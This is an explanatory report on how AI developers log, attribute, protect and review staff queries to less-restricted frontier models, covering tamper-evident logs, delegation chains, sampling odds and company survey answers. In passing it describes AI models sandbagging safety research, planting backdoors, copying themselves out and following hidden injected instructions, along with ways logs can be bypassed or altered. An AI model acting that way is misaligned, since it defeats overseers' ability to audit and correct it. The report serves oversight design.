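# Logging, Audit Trails and Accountability for Staff Queries to Frontier AI Models

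## Who uses less-restricted models inside AI developers, and what accountability requires

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, let their staff use those models before the public can, often with fewer safeguards. These staff are employees and contractors, including people whom outside vendors pay to chat with a model and rate its answers. Most of this use is presumably ordinary work, such as writing code or testing a new model. But the same access could help someone build a weapon, break into a network or steal the company's research, and it is hard to hold that person to account without a record of who asked the model for what.

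Internal deployment means making a model available only inside the company that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for governing it. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for six months. They may keep later models internal for longer, because a model that can do an AI researcher's job could be worth more to its developer than to paying customers, and because rivals learn little from a model they cannot use. But developers have less incentive to make a model safe when no customer sees it, safeguards often reduce capability, and policymakers have concentrated on public release. Stix and colleagues therefore want rules on who may use an internal model and for what, a board to supervise decisions about access and use, and both technical monitoring and human review. Their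 proposals draw partly on the regulation of biological agents and new chemicals, where limits on internal access and use recur.

Stix and colleagues acknowledged in April 2025 that much of this was conjecture, because companies had published so little about their internal practice. Later evidence supports the claim about timing. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. In August 2026 the company disclosed a stronger system, "Model 2", which it has no plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily.

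### Models without the usual safeguards

Public models commonly have two protections against harmful requests. Developers train the model to refuse them, and some also run a blocking classifier, a separate program that reads prompts and answers and stops those on a forbidden subject such as biological weapons. A less-restricted model is any model that people use without some of the public version's safeguards. One kind is the helpful-only model, which follows instructions but lacks the refusal training, so it complies with harmful requests too. Because the two protections are independent, a developer can also change the classifiers alone. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public model Fable 5 have identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but Fable 5 runs behind broader classifiers, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. Staff have good reasons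 to want a less-restricted model. For example, a tester who needs to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack learns little from a refusal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives accurate testing and defensive security work as the reasons for reducing safeguards.

Removing a model's safeguards makes a measurable difference. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent on the grading scheme, against 25 per cent for those with only the internet, though every participant made critical errors. Getting similar help from a protected model takes effort. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to get past an earlier set of classifiers on eight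 questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours by Anthropic's estimate. On seven of the eight questions, their answers still contained less of the relevant detail than a helpful-only model's, partly because contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed. An employee using a helpful-only model with no classifier does not need to make that effort.

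### How staff reach a model

Stix and colleagues distinguish between access for the whole company, for selected teams, and for a few individuals such as the leadership. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, but also the number who might notice misuse. What a company can record also depends on the technical route through which staff access the model.

The simplest way for staff to use a less-restricted model is through an internal chat window, much like the public product. Staff sign in, so the company can store a name with each query.

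Programs reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher send it ten thousand test questions overnight. The program identifies itself with a key, similar to a long password. A key may belong to one person or to a service account, which is a login for a program or a team. An API may also let its user write the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every query. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who can do this could tell a model to always act in the employee's own interest.

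Coding agents are programs that let a model read files, run commands and check its own work over many steps. One sentence from an engineer can set off hundreds of queries that the engineer never sees, and an agent can start further agents. Agents can also do real damage. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company routinely gives its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

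Some staff work directly on a computing cluster, the large group of machines on which a developer trains and runs its models. A researcher there may load a copy of a model and query it without going through the chat or API services, which can keep a copy of everything that passes through them. Jobs on the cluster therefore need their own logging, and that logging can fail. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee set an agent to work on a sensitive cluster while the company was not logging that employee's AI use.

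Vendor platforms for human feedback give model access to people the developer does not employ. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 of these people held about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most could hold open-ended conversations. They had been vetted by the vendors but not by Anthropic, and a single setting had turned off both the biological classifiers and the logging of what those classifiers would have caught.

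Because the routes differ so much, readers learn little from a statement that a company "monitors internal use" unless it also gives the share of use that the company logs or reviews. For Anthropic's internal traffic, ai.rud.is lists review coverage ranging from every completion of one type on common agent tools to 0.02 per cent of traffic that fits no other category.

### Four questions to ask about a query

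A log is a stored record of an event, in this case a query, its answer, and details such as the time and the account. Whether it makes anybody accountable depends on four questions:

1. Does the company log the query?
2. Does anyone review it, whether with software or by reading it?
3. Does the record lead to one identified person? (This is attribution.)
4. Who controls the record: who can read, change or delete it, and how long does the company keep it?

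In a hypothetical case, an engineer who works on speech recognition asks a helpful-only model for code that breaks into a common make of office router. The request is unrelated to the engineer's job. It goes through the API from a script that the engineer's team uses for tests, and the company's API service logs the prompt, the answer, the time and the account.

Nobody has looked at the record. The company's review software examines one conversation in 500 on that route, and it did not select this one. Three weeks later, a break-in elsewhere leads the security team to search the whole log, and an analyst opens the record. The account name is "eval-runner", a service account that eleven people share, so the analyst can identify the team but not the engineer.

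Even if the company had issued personal keys, so that the record named the engineer, any member of the engineer's team could edit or delete the record, because the team administers the storage that holds the log. An analyst who found no record could not tell whether the query had ever happened, and the engineer could claim that a colleague had changed any record that remained. If the security team had begun its search three weeks later than it did, a 30-day retention period, after which the company deletes its logs, would have removed the record even if nobody meant to hide anything.

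A company can also do well on a later question and badly on an earlier one. It may know from sign-in records who used a model and when, but have kept none of the text. It may protect its log well against tampering while half its researchers work on a cluster that never writes to it.

Security specialists call logs an audit trail when they are complete and protected enough to reconstruct who did what, and when. This requires logging, attribution and control. Review is a separate effort. A perfect audit trail that nobody reads will help an investigator after the damage is done but prevent very little, except by deterring people who know it exists.

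*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, divides the subject differently, into logging, analysis and enforcement. It calls for companies, at a minimum, to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up whatever looks concerning. It does not treat attribution and control as separate categories. This makes sense because the essay is mainly about the risk of a model deceiving its users, but the scheme does not cover enough to address the conduct of the users themselves.

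### What records could deter or reveal

An insider is a person with authorised access who might misuse it. Stix and colleagues list several things a "rogue employee" could do in a footnote, but they place such misuse outside the scope of their argument, which rests on loss of control over AI systems and undetected accumulation of power. Their argument for governing internal deployment therefore only partly supports monitoring staff, and the rest of the case for monitoring has to come from the particular harms that insiders could cause.

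Developers have written most about the risk of models helping with weapons or cyberattacks, usually with outside customers in mind. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, also aims to prevent dangerous use "within Anthropic itself". In its safeguards report, Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make progress towards a biological weapon. If so, attribution and retention matter more than inspecting single messages, because one question about growing a microbe would look like curiosity unless it could be linked to forty others from the same person over two months. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic applies the same reasoning to hacking campaigns as it moves towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. Anthropic concedes that it may be wrong about the weeks and months and that someone might get a usable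 plan in one sitting, in which case a log would mostly help the investigation afterwards.

Stix and colleagues expect internal models to have access to a company's code, including its most sensitive algorithms, for instance to review changes. An employee who isn't allowed to open a document could then steal its secrets by questioning a model that can open it, and the query log might hold the only trace. These logs matter more because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), as amended in May 2025, did not require protection against sophisticated insiders in the security standard for its more capable models.

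The footnote also includes tampering with models. An employee could subtly alter the next model's training data or evaluation measures to give it a hidden loyalty to that employee, which its successors would inherit. Query logs would catch this only if the employee used a model to do the work. Such use is increasingly likely, since The Next Web reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its production systems. An employee who edited the data by hand would leave traces only in other records, if at all.

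The remaining harm is covert use by a few people to gain power. Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose internal models speed up its own research so much that, before any government notices, it gathers enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions. They cite no real case. This scenario changes the order of the four questions. When the suspect is a junior contractor, the company mainly needs to know who typed the query. When the suspects run the company, they may also decide who reads the logs and when to delete them, so even a complete record is of little use if only they control it.

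### Misuse by a person and misbehaviour by a model

The same log may also show a model doing something that nobody asked for. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which covers any computation that could influence a model's output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles. Anthropic's list of dangerous pathways includes a model deliberately doing poor work on safety research, putting back doors in code, and copying itself out of the company.

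A reviewer looking for misconduct by a model compares what the model did with what the user asked for. When staff misuse a model, the request itself is the evidence. The model has done as it was told, which is normal for a helpful-only model, so the reviewer has to compare the request with the person's job. The content of a request is not enough to establish misuse, because some staff write alarming prompts as part of their job. When Anthropic searched its stored contractor conversations for harmful biology, the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find weaknesses.

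One of the two internal monitors that ai.rud.is describes at Anthropic checks only the model's output. That can be enough to detect a misbehaving model, but it leaves out the prompt, where a person's intention is most likely to show. The controls that Anthropic announced in August 2026 are meant to keep employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections, which is a precaution against carelessness. Anthropic's roadmap goes further: by January 2027, the company plans to keep central records of its critical development work and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

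Using one record for both searches helps when blame is in dispute. If an agent deletes a colleague's files, the prompt may show whether the engineer ordered the deletion, gave a careless instruction, or asked for something else.

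## How an audit trail works, and what review can detect in theory

The company in the router example had a record of the request but could not name the engineer who sent it. An audit trail can lead to the engineer only if several steps work in turn, starting when the model answers and ending when somebody decides what to do about it.

### From the query to a decision

The best place to log staff queries is the shared service that runs the model. Queries from a chat window, a script or an agent all reach the model through it, so one logging program there covers them all. If each tool keeps its own log instead, somebody can launch a new tool without one. Security engineers call the underlying principle complete mediation, which means checking every protected operation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that agents make this principle harder to apply,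 because one action by an agent can affect several tools and outside services. Logging at the shared service misses queries to copies of a model that researchers load separately on the cluster, so the company also needs to log who copies the weights.

The record then needs the right fields. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, lists fields for logging what agents do, including the agent, the person it acts for, the resource, the permissions used and a number that links related events. The list has no field for the text of a query, since its subject is agents that call tools such as payment systems. For staff queries the text matters most. A version adapted to them might look like this:

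| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Verified person, and their job at the time | Who asked, and whether the request fits the job |
| Account, key and device | Whether somebody else could have used the login |
| Time, from the server's own clock | The order of events |
| Model version and safeguards in force | Whether the model was helpful-only, and which classifiers were off |
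| System prompt, prompt, attached files and answer | What the person wanted and what they got |
| Agent, and a number shared by all queries in one task | Which queries followed from one instruction |
| Result of any automatic check | Whether software blocked or flagged the query |

A record can be useless if it leaves out details. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found that a draft internet standard requires agents' logs to include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log entry that read "asked for help with code" would have the same defect.

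To fill in the first field, the company has to tie each account to one employee. Most large companies can do this with single sign-on, where staff use one company login for every internal service. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes linking such logins to personnel records, so that a person's access changes when they join, change roles or leave. Contractors are harder to identify, because a vendor may know who its workers are while the developer sees only account numbers. Attribution then depends on the vendor's records too.

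The log should be out of reach of the people whose queries it contains. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) studies how to protect a log on a machine that an attacker might take over. Their earlier paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the simplest solution, which is for the machine to send each entry to a trusted machine as soon as it writes it. This works if the connection is fast and reliable, as it presumably is on an AI developer's internal network. The developer also needs to encrypt the stored text, because a complete log of staff queries would collect many of its secrets in one place.

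A company has to keep its logs for longer than the misuse they are meant to reveal. If someone spreads fifty questions over ten weeks, a 30-day log never covers even half of that period. Keeping everything for years has drawbacks, but the company can erase the text of old queries and keep the rest of the record. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, erases the encrypted content of old entries but never deletes the entries themselves. If a company applied this to staff queries, it could show years later that a certain person used a certain model on a certain day, even after erasing the text.

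Review begins with an alert, raised either by software or by a person reading a sample of queries. An analyst then looks at the query's text, the staff member's job and their other queries, and decides whether there is an innocent explanation. Asking the staff member is often the quickest way to find out. The company may also suspend their access while it investigates. It should record the analyst's decision and reasons so that others can later tell whether an analyst dismissed the alert after careful review or everyone ignored it.

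Software could do part of this review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* aims to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate misuse with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks carried out through some of the company's products. That goal mainly concerns outside users. An employee could lose their job over a mistaken finding, so the case for having a human decide is stronger when the user is an employee.

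### Where attribution breaks

The simplest problem is shared credentials, such as a service account like the one in the router example or an API key in a script that a whole team can read. One failure the Coalition for Secure AI describes is an agent that reuses an engineer's credentials to change live systems, leaving only ambiguous logs under a shared identity. The Coalition's guidance tells organisations to eliminate shared accounts in the first phase of adoption, but it also allows cooperating agents to share a service account with a group label. This would bring back the ambiguity unless each agent's entries also named a person.

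Personal keys don't fully solve this, because an agent often uses its user's login. South reports that systems often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it. The log then includes a person's name but doesn't separate what the engineer typed from what the agent decided to do. The problem grows when the agent starts other agents, which may run for hours after the engineer has gone home.

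The remedy is a chain of delegation that leads back to a named person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes building it from three tokens, small signed files that a program presents with a request. One identifies the user and another the agent. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires. A service that receives a request can check the signatures and log both names.

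Suppose an engineer signs in and gives agent A permission to read one code repository and query two models for eight hours. Agent A starts agent B to write some tests and gives it permission to query one of the models for an hour. When B sends a query, the record contains the whole chain from the engineer through A to B. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that organisations narrow permissions at each step, limit the length of a chain, and ensure that cancelling one delegation cancels everything below it. An investigator can rebuild the chain by retrieving all entries with the same task number and sorting them by depth. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) also describes delegation that is valid only if several people approve it, which a company could require for agents that use a helpful-only model.

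An agent can pass permission down such a chain in two main ways. It can ask a central server for a narrower token at each step, or it can use a type of token that any holder can narrow without contacting the server. South notes that the central method is slower but makes permission easier to withdraw, whereas the problem of withdrawing a token that agents have already passed on offline is largely unsolved. The central method also helps hold staff to account, because the server keeps its own list of permissions and the agents cannot write to it.

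One of Zhao's constructed examples shows why that list matters. A firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. Its agent sends one, and the agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's account, but the authorisation server has no record of any permission covering the email. If the server's records are complete, the email broke the rule regardless of the agent's log. Even a valid permission would not establish what the employee understood or intended. Similarly, when an agent follows instructions hidden in a document it was reading, the chain leads to the engineer who started the agent, and only the stored prompts and documents can show that the engineer never asked for the result.

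Much of this is still under development. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST was still asking the public how to tie agents' actions back to human authorisation, in its draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). By November, Zhou and Zhang could list several working designs, but common industry protocols still offered only coarse permissions. South thinks existing login standards work well when one organisation controls all the systems and the agent works while the user waits. An AI developer's internal tools often meet the first condition, but vendor platforms do not. Long-running agents do not meet the second. No popular protocol supports an agent that takes instructions from a team, for example in a shared chat channel.

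### Detecting changes to the log

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has altered the record since the model answered. The usual method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter changes the fingerprint. With a good hash function, there is no publicly known practical way to find two texts that share a fingerprint.

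In a hash chain, each new fingerprint covers both the new record and the previous fingerprint. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write this as

C<sub>i</sub> = H(C<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ X<sub>i</sub>)

where X<sub>i</sub> is record number i, C<sub>i</sub> is the fingerprint after that record, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text.

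In a toy version, each record is a three-digit number and the fingerprint starts at 0. For each record, the system multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the record and keeps the last three digits. Record 2 is the router request.

| Record | Content | Original fingerprint | If someone changes record 2 to 088 | If someone deletes record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
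| 2 | 087 | 971 | 972 | – |
| 3 | 655 | 452 | 459 | 539 |
| 4 | 230 | 394 | 443 | 003 |

Anyone who noted the last fingerprint, 394, can recompute the chain later and discover either change. Someone could easily cheat a rule this simple by changing record 3 to 648, which would bring the altered chain back to 452 and hide the edit. With a real hash function, finding such a replacement is infeasible.

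An easier option for someone who controls the whole log is to change record 2 and recalculate every later fingerprint. The new chain is then consistent, and *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that an auditor can detect the change only by comparing the chain with a fingerprint stored elsewhere. Somebody outside the team therefore has to hold the original fingerprint, 394.

Schneier and Kelsey add a secret key that changes with every entry. The logging machine first shares a key with a trusted machine. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute a code that authenticates the entry, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. Since nobody can run the hash backwards, an attacker who takes over at three o'clock obtains the current key but cannot forge an entry from two o'clock. The trusted machine knows the first key, so it can recalculate all the others and check the log. Schneier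 and Kelsey acknowledge that after the takeover, the attacker can make the machine write anything. They also acknowledge that cryptography can't stop anyone from deleting entries, and that the trusted machine learns of a deletion only when it next checks the log. The scheme is useful against an intruder who arrives late but offers little against an administrator who has controlled the logging machine from the start.

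Crosby and Wallach assume that harder case, in which nobody trusts the log's operator at all. They also address how much work checking takes. To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor needs every entry between it and the latest fingerprint. In a log of 80 million events, checking one entry requires 40 million hashes on average.

A Merkle tree greatly reduces this. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the resulting fingerprints together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single fingerprint, the root, covers everything. To check record 3 in a log of eight, an auditor who has the root needs three other fingerprints: those of record 4, records 1 and 2 together, and records 5 to 8 together. The auditor hashes record 3 and combines the result with each of these in turn, which should produce the root. If it does not, something has changed.

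Doubling the log to sixteen records adds one level to the tree, and therefore one fingerprint to the check. So checking one entry among n takes about log₂(n) hashes, the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1. For 80 million records, that is a little over 26. Crosby and Wallach's version needs somewhat more, partly because its proofs also cover the path to the newest record, but a complete proof still took only about 3,100 bytes.

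Their design can also prove that records have only been added to a log, not changed or removed. An auditor who kept last month's root can demand proof that today's log begins with exactly the same records. Someone has to request this proof, because an operator who knows that no one will ever check a particular root can freely alter the records it covers.

Records in the tree can also be tagged. If the company tagged every query to a helpful-only model, an auditor could obtain those queries without receiving the rest of the log, along with proof that the operator had omitted none of the logged ones. Tagging also lets an operator delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others, so a retention limit need not weaken the protection.

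Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. At that rate, it could have logged the year's worth of contractor exchanges that The Next Web reported, roughly 133 million, in about 21 hours. Merkle trees also work at scale. *Right to History* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that covers billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

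### Queries that never reached the log

None of these methods can prove that a query took place if nobody logged it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that all of them do. Zhao writes more generally, "No field reveals an event that was never written". Financial auditors likewise check separately that recorded events happened and that every event was recorded.

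A second record, written by a different system, helps reveal gaps in the log if every query must also reach it. The company compares the two in both directions. Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim. If a company claims to log every staff query to its helpful-only models, one query that appears only in the second record contradicts the claim. The claim is supported only if the second record is complete and every entry has a match. If part of the second record is missing and no contradiction has turned up, the claim is undecidable. A company's public statement will rarely include that verdict, even when it is accurate. Even if the records match perfectly, a query may have avoided both.

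The second record might come from a network gateway or from the computing hardware. A model can't answer without using processor time, so in principle a company could check whether the logged queries account for all the time its chips were busy. Suppose one group of chips was busy for 1,000 hours in a week and the logged work accounts for 940. The other 60 hours might be failed jobs, tests or unlogged queries, and someone should find out which. But fifty questions that each take 20 seconds would use only 17 minutes, while a 1 per cent error in the estimate of the logged work would be about nine hours. This check could expose large unlogged projects, but it would probably miss one person asking a few dangerous questions.

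More exact methods would have to verify individual computations. Anthropic's roadmap lists "provable inference" as one of its long-range security projects. The roadmap does not define the term, but the name suggests a way to prove which model produced a given output from a given input. In May 2026, the company postponed the target for the first phase of these projects from that month to the end of September.

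### What a sample can catch

People cannot read millions of queries, so a company may have them read a random sample. Let s be the share of queries that reviewers read and n the number of queries that would reveal a particular person's misuse. The chance that reviewers skip any one of them is 1−s. The chance that they skip all n is (1−s)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance that they read at least one is

1 − (1−s)<sup>n</sup>

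| Share reviewed | 10 relevant queries | 50 relevant queries | 300 relevant queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.2% (1 in 500) | 2% | 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | almost 100% |

Reviewing a small sample can therefore give a good chance of catching someone who asks many revealing questions, but a poor chance if they need only ten. The top row uses the lowest review coverage that ai.rud.is lists for any part of Anthropic's internal traffic, and the second uses the coverage in the router example.

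These figures are optimistic because they assume that a reviewer recognises every relevant query they read. If reviewers recognise only half, the 95 per cent in the table falls to 78 per cent and the 39 per cent to 22 per cent. They could recognise far fewer when each question looks innocent by itself.

The formula also assumes that reviewers select each query independently, which they often do not. If the company samples whole conversations and all fifty questions are in one conversation, a 1 per cent sample has a 1 per cent chance of including any of them, compared with 39 per cent if it samples queries separately. Coverage may also differ by route. A company that reviews 2 per cent of chats and nothing on its cluster might truthfully report an average of 1 per cent, but it would have no chance of catching someone who worked only on the cluster.

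Reviewers could instead sample people, choosing 1 per cent of staff at random each week and reading all their queries from that week. Someone who misused a model for eight weeks would have only an 8 per cent chance of being selected, but the reviewer would see that week's questions together. Which method is better depends mostly on whether a single query would look wrong by itself.

### False alarms

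Software can examine every query, which removes the sampling problem, but when misuse is rare, most of the people it flags can be innocent. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 misuse its models, and its software flags 90 per cent of the misusers and 1 per cent of everyone else. On average, it will flag 4.5 misusers and about 50 innocent people (1 per cent of 4,995), so only about one flagged person in twelve will have misused the models.

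Even with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false positive rate, most alarms are false because the base rate, the share of staff who misuse models, is so low. With a thousand innocent people for every misuser, the software raises about ten false alarms per misuser. Catching all five misusers would hardly change the proportion, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would leave about five false alarms beside the four or five true ones. The number of false alarms also depends on how often the software assesses each person. If 1 per cent is the monthly rate, analysts will deal with about 600 false alarms a year.

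A second check can remove most false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Suppose the company runs a second check, with the same error rates, on everyone the first one flags. If the mistakes are independent, the expected number of false alarms falls from 50 to 0.5, while the company still catches four of the five misusers on average. But independence is a strong assumption. If both checks react to the names of dangerous microbes, they will both flag the biologist who tests the company's safeguards, and the second check will remove few of the errors. Anthropic's search of its contractor conversations suggests that such errors can be highly concentrated, since most of the transcripts it flagged as high risk came from its own teams or from red-teaming.

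The second check therefore needs different information from the first. A person's job, current project and assigned tests are good candidates. Some hospitals already look for this kind of legitimate explanation when they audit access to patients' records. The company should not exempt people whose job involves dangerous subjects, because they may also be best able to misuse the answers. Since most flagged staff will be innocent, the first response to an alert should be a question that an innocent person can easily answer.

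### Certainty and severity

Records may also prevent misuse by people who expect the company to find it. Cesare Beccaria, an Italian jurist, argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that a moderate punishment deters better when it is certain than a terrible one does when people hope to escape it. The economist Gary Becker gave the question a mathematical form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the simplest version, a person gains g from an offence, faces a probability p of being caught and punished, and would lose F if punished. The offence does not pay when

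p × F > g

For someone indifferent to risk, doubling the probability of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker showed that people who like risk respond more to the probability and people who avoid it respond more to the penalty. So the theory alone does not establish that the probability of punishment matters more than the size of the penalty.

An employer does have reason to favour certainty, because its penalties are limited. It can dismiss someone and perhaps sue them or report them to the police, but it can't make dismissal several times worse. It has more room to raise p, the probability of a penalty. Suppose a company logs 90 per cent of misuse, and its reviewers have a 40 per cent chance of reading a relevant query, recognise half of the misuse they read, and can name the person in 80 per cent of cases. If these chances are independent, p is about 14 per cent.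 If dismissal would cost an employee $500,000 in future income, the expected penalty is $72,000. Having software examine every logged query, with the same rate of recognition, would raise p to 36 per cent and the expected penalty to $180,000.

Deterrence depends on how likely staff think they are to be caught. Excellent review deters nobody if staff have never heard of it, while a feared programme that does little real reviewing may have some effect until staff find out. Evidence on how monitored staff behave is therefore more informative than the formula. Careless investigations also weaken deterrence, because staff have less to gain by behaving well if the company punishes innocent people too.

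Some people will not respond to any penalty an employer can impose. An insider who intends to kill many people will hardly care about losing a job, so a record of their queries is useful only if somebody reads it before the attack.

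## What developers say they record and review

Whether anyone reads such a record in time depends on each company's practice, which outsiders know about mainly from the companies themselves. Several companies have answered a survey that asked directly about logging. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published accounts of how they monitor the AI agents that their staff use.

### Answers to a survey

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index and sends them a questionnaire. Question 25 in the late 2025 edition asked which safeguards a company requires when it makes a frontier model broadly available to its own staff. One option was to log all inputs and outputs from internal use and keep them for at least 30 days. Companies could tick several options or write their own answer.

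The Future of Life Institute had asked the same question for its July 2025 edition, which has answers from OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The later edition covers those three (Zhipu under its new name, Z.ai) as well as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Safeguard for broad internal use | Zhipu AI, July 2025 | xAI, July 2025 | Companies ticking it in late 2025, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
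| Protections against misuse that run while the model answers | Yes | No | 1 |
| Helpful-only models only for staff who apply with a research need, and for a limited time | Yes | No | 2 |
| Logging all inputs and outputs for at least 30 days | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Analysing all interactions for abnormal activity, including harmful use | Yes | No | 0 |
| Live monitoring that edits or replaces suspicious outputs | Yes | No | 0 |

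The later edition covers more companies but has fewer ticks. Zhipu ticked all five safeguards in July, including the analysis of every interaction. No company ticked that option a few months later, so Zhipu must have changed its answer or skipped the question. Zhipu and xAI both ticked the logging option in July, and at least one of them did not tick it again. It seems more likely that a different employee filled in the form or read the question more strictly than that a company stopped logging. Either way, a tick is weak evidence of what a company does.

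xAI's answers from July are an odd pair. It reported logging everything that staff send to a model and everything they get back, but it also reported having no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. Both can be true, since a company can store text without deciding what to do with it. In that case the logs may exist without any process for reading them.

OpenAI ticked none of the options in either edition. It referred to its answer to the previous question, where it cited its Preparedness Framework, a public policy on dangerous capabilities. Under that policy, models that reach or are forecast to reach a "Critical" level of capability need additional safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI releases them. OpenAI wrote that it had no such models at the time. Its response does not establish whether it was logging its staff's queries. Another company wrote in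 late 2025 that its safeguards depended on "product surface, classifier and harm type, and use case", which could be true whether it logs nearly everything or very little.

The restriction on helpful-only models may improve accountability more than its wording suggests. If staff have to apply for access, the company has a record of who applied, when and why, and can compare their queries with the research they proposed.

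The question about logging doesn't cover whether the log identifies who made each query or who can change the log. A company could truthfully answer yes if its log showed only the account name "eval-runner", or if engineers on its evaluation team could delete entries.

The institute released a newer edition of the index in July 2026. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies and ranked Anthropic first. The grades cover subjects ranging from governance to military work, so a good grade is weak evidence that a company logs its staff's queries.

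### What Anthropic recommends and what it plans

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a table with one column summarising what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. Another column gives recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

The strongest passage about staff is in the recommendations for the industry. Once AI can automate AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that its models would not significantly help even malicious employees with the highest level of access to cause a catastrophe. The developer has to account for internal tools that are less restricted than its public products. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy and "strong internal compartmentalization, controls and/or monitoring"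 to stop employees and contractors from getting around it. These restraints would apply to everyone, including the chief executive, whereas few other proposals would do much to restrain a company's own leaders.

However, the words "and/or" mean that a developer could follow the recommendation with strict access controls and no monitoring of queries. The recommendation also applies only above a high threshold, which is met when models could replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic has said that its systems might plausibly automate such work as soon as early 2027.

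The policy has a much lower threshold for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, and Anthropic already applies the matching protections. But the industry recommendations at that level cover harm through public products or stolen models, not through staff use of an internal model. A helpful-only model that could help a stranger make a weapon could also help an employee. One possible reason for the omission is that employees are comparatively few and the company chose them. That reason is weaker for contractors, whom Anthropic did not vet.

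Under the "eyes on everything" goal in its roadmap, Anthropic aims to have central records, and AI that searches them, by 1 January 2027. The goal is more demanding than the industry recommendation in one respect, because it requires records, but it includes no promise to restrain the chief executive.

It is also unclear whether the plan covers ordinary queries. Anthropic promises records of "critical AI development activities" but does not define the term in the roadmap. Starting a training run or changing its data would presumably count, but an engineer's conversation with a helpful-only model about growing a microbe might not. Anthropic says the goal is meant to prevent theft or sabotage of its models, keep Claude in line with its written principles, and ensure that nobody has manipulated its training. Someone could use a model to harm people outside the company without undermining any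 of these aims.

Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress. In March 2026 it finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. In May it decided against setting a new retention goal with a date, because it was already running a major project on retention for some future models and thought its internal processes would provide enough pressure. The roadmap gives no retention period for staff queries.

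All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) can read an unredacted version of the roadmap. Employees may therefore know much more than the public about how the company plans to monitor them, which could help with deterrence. Vendors' contractors do not receive the unredacted version.

### How much Anthropic logs and reviews

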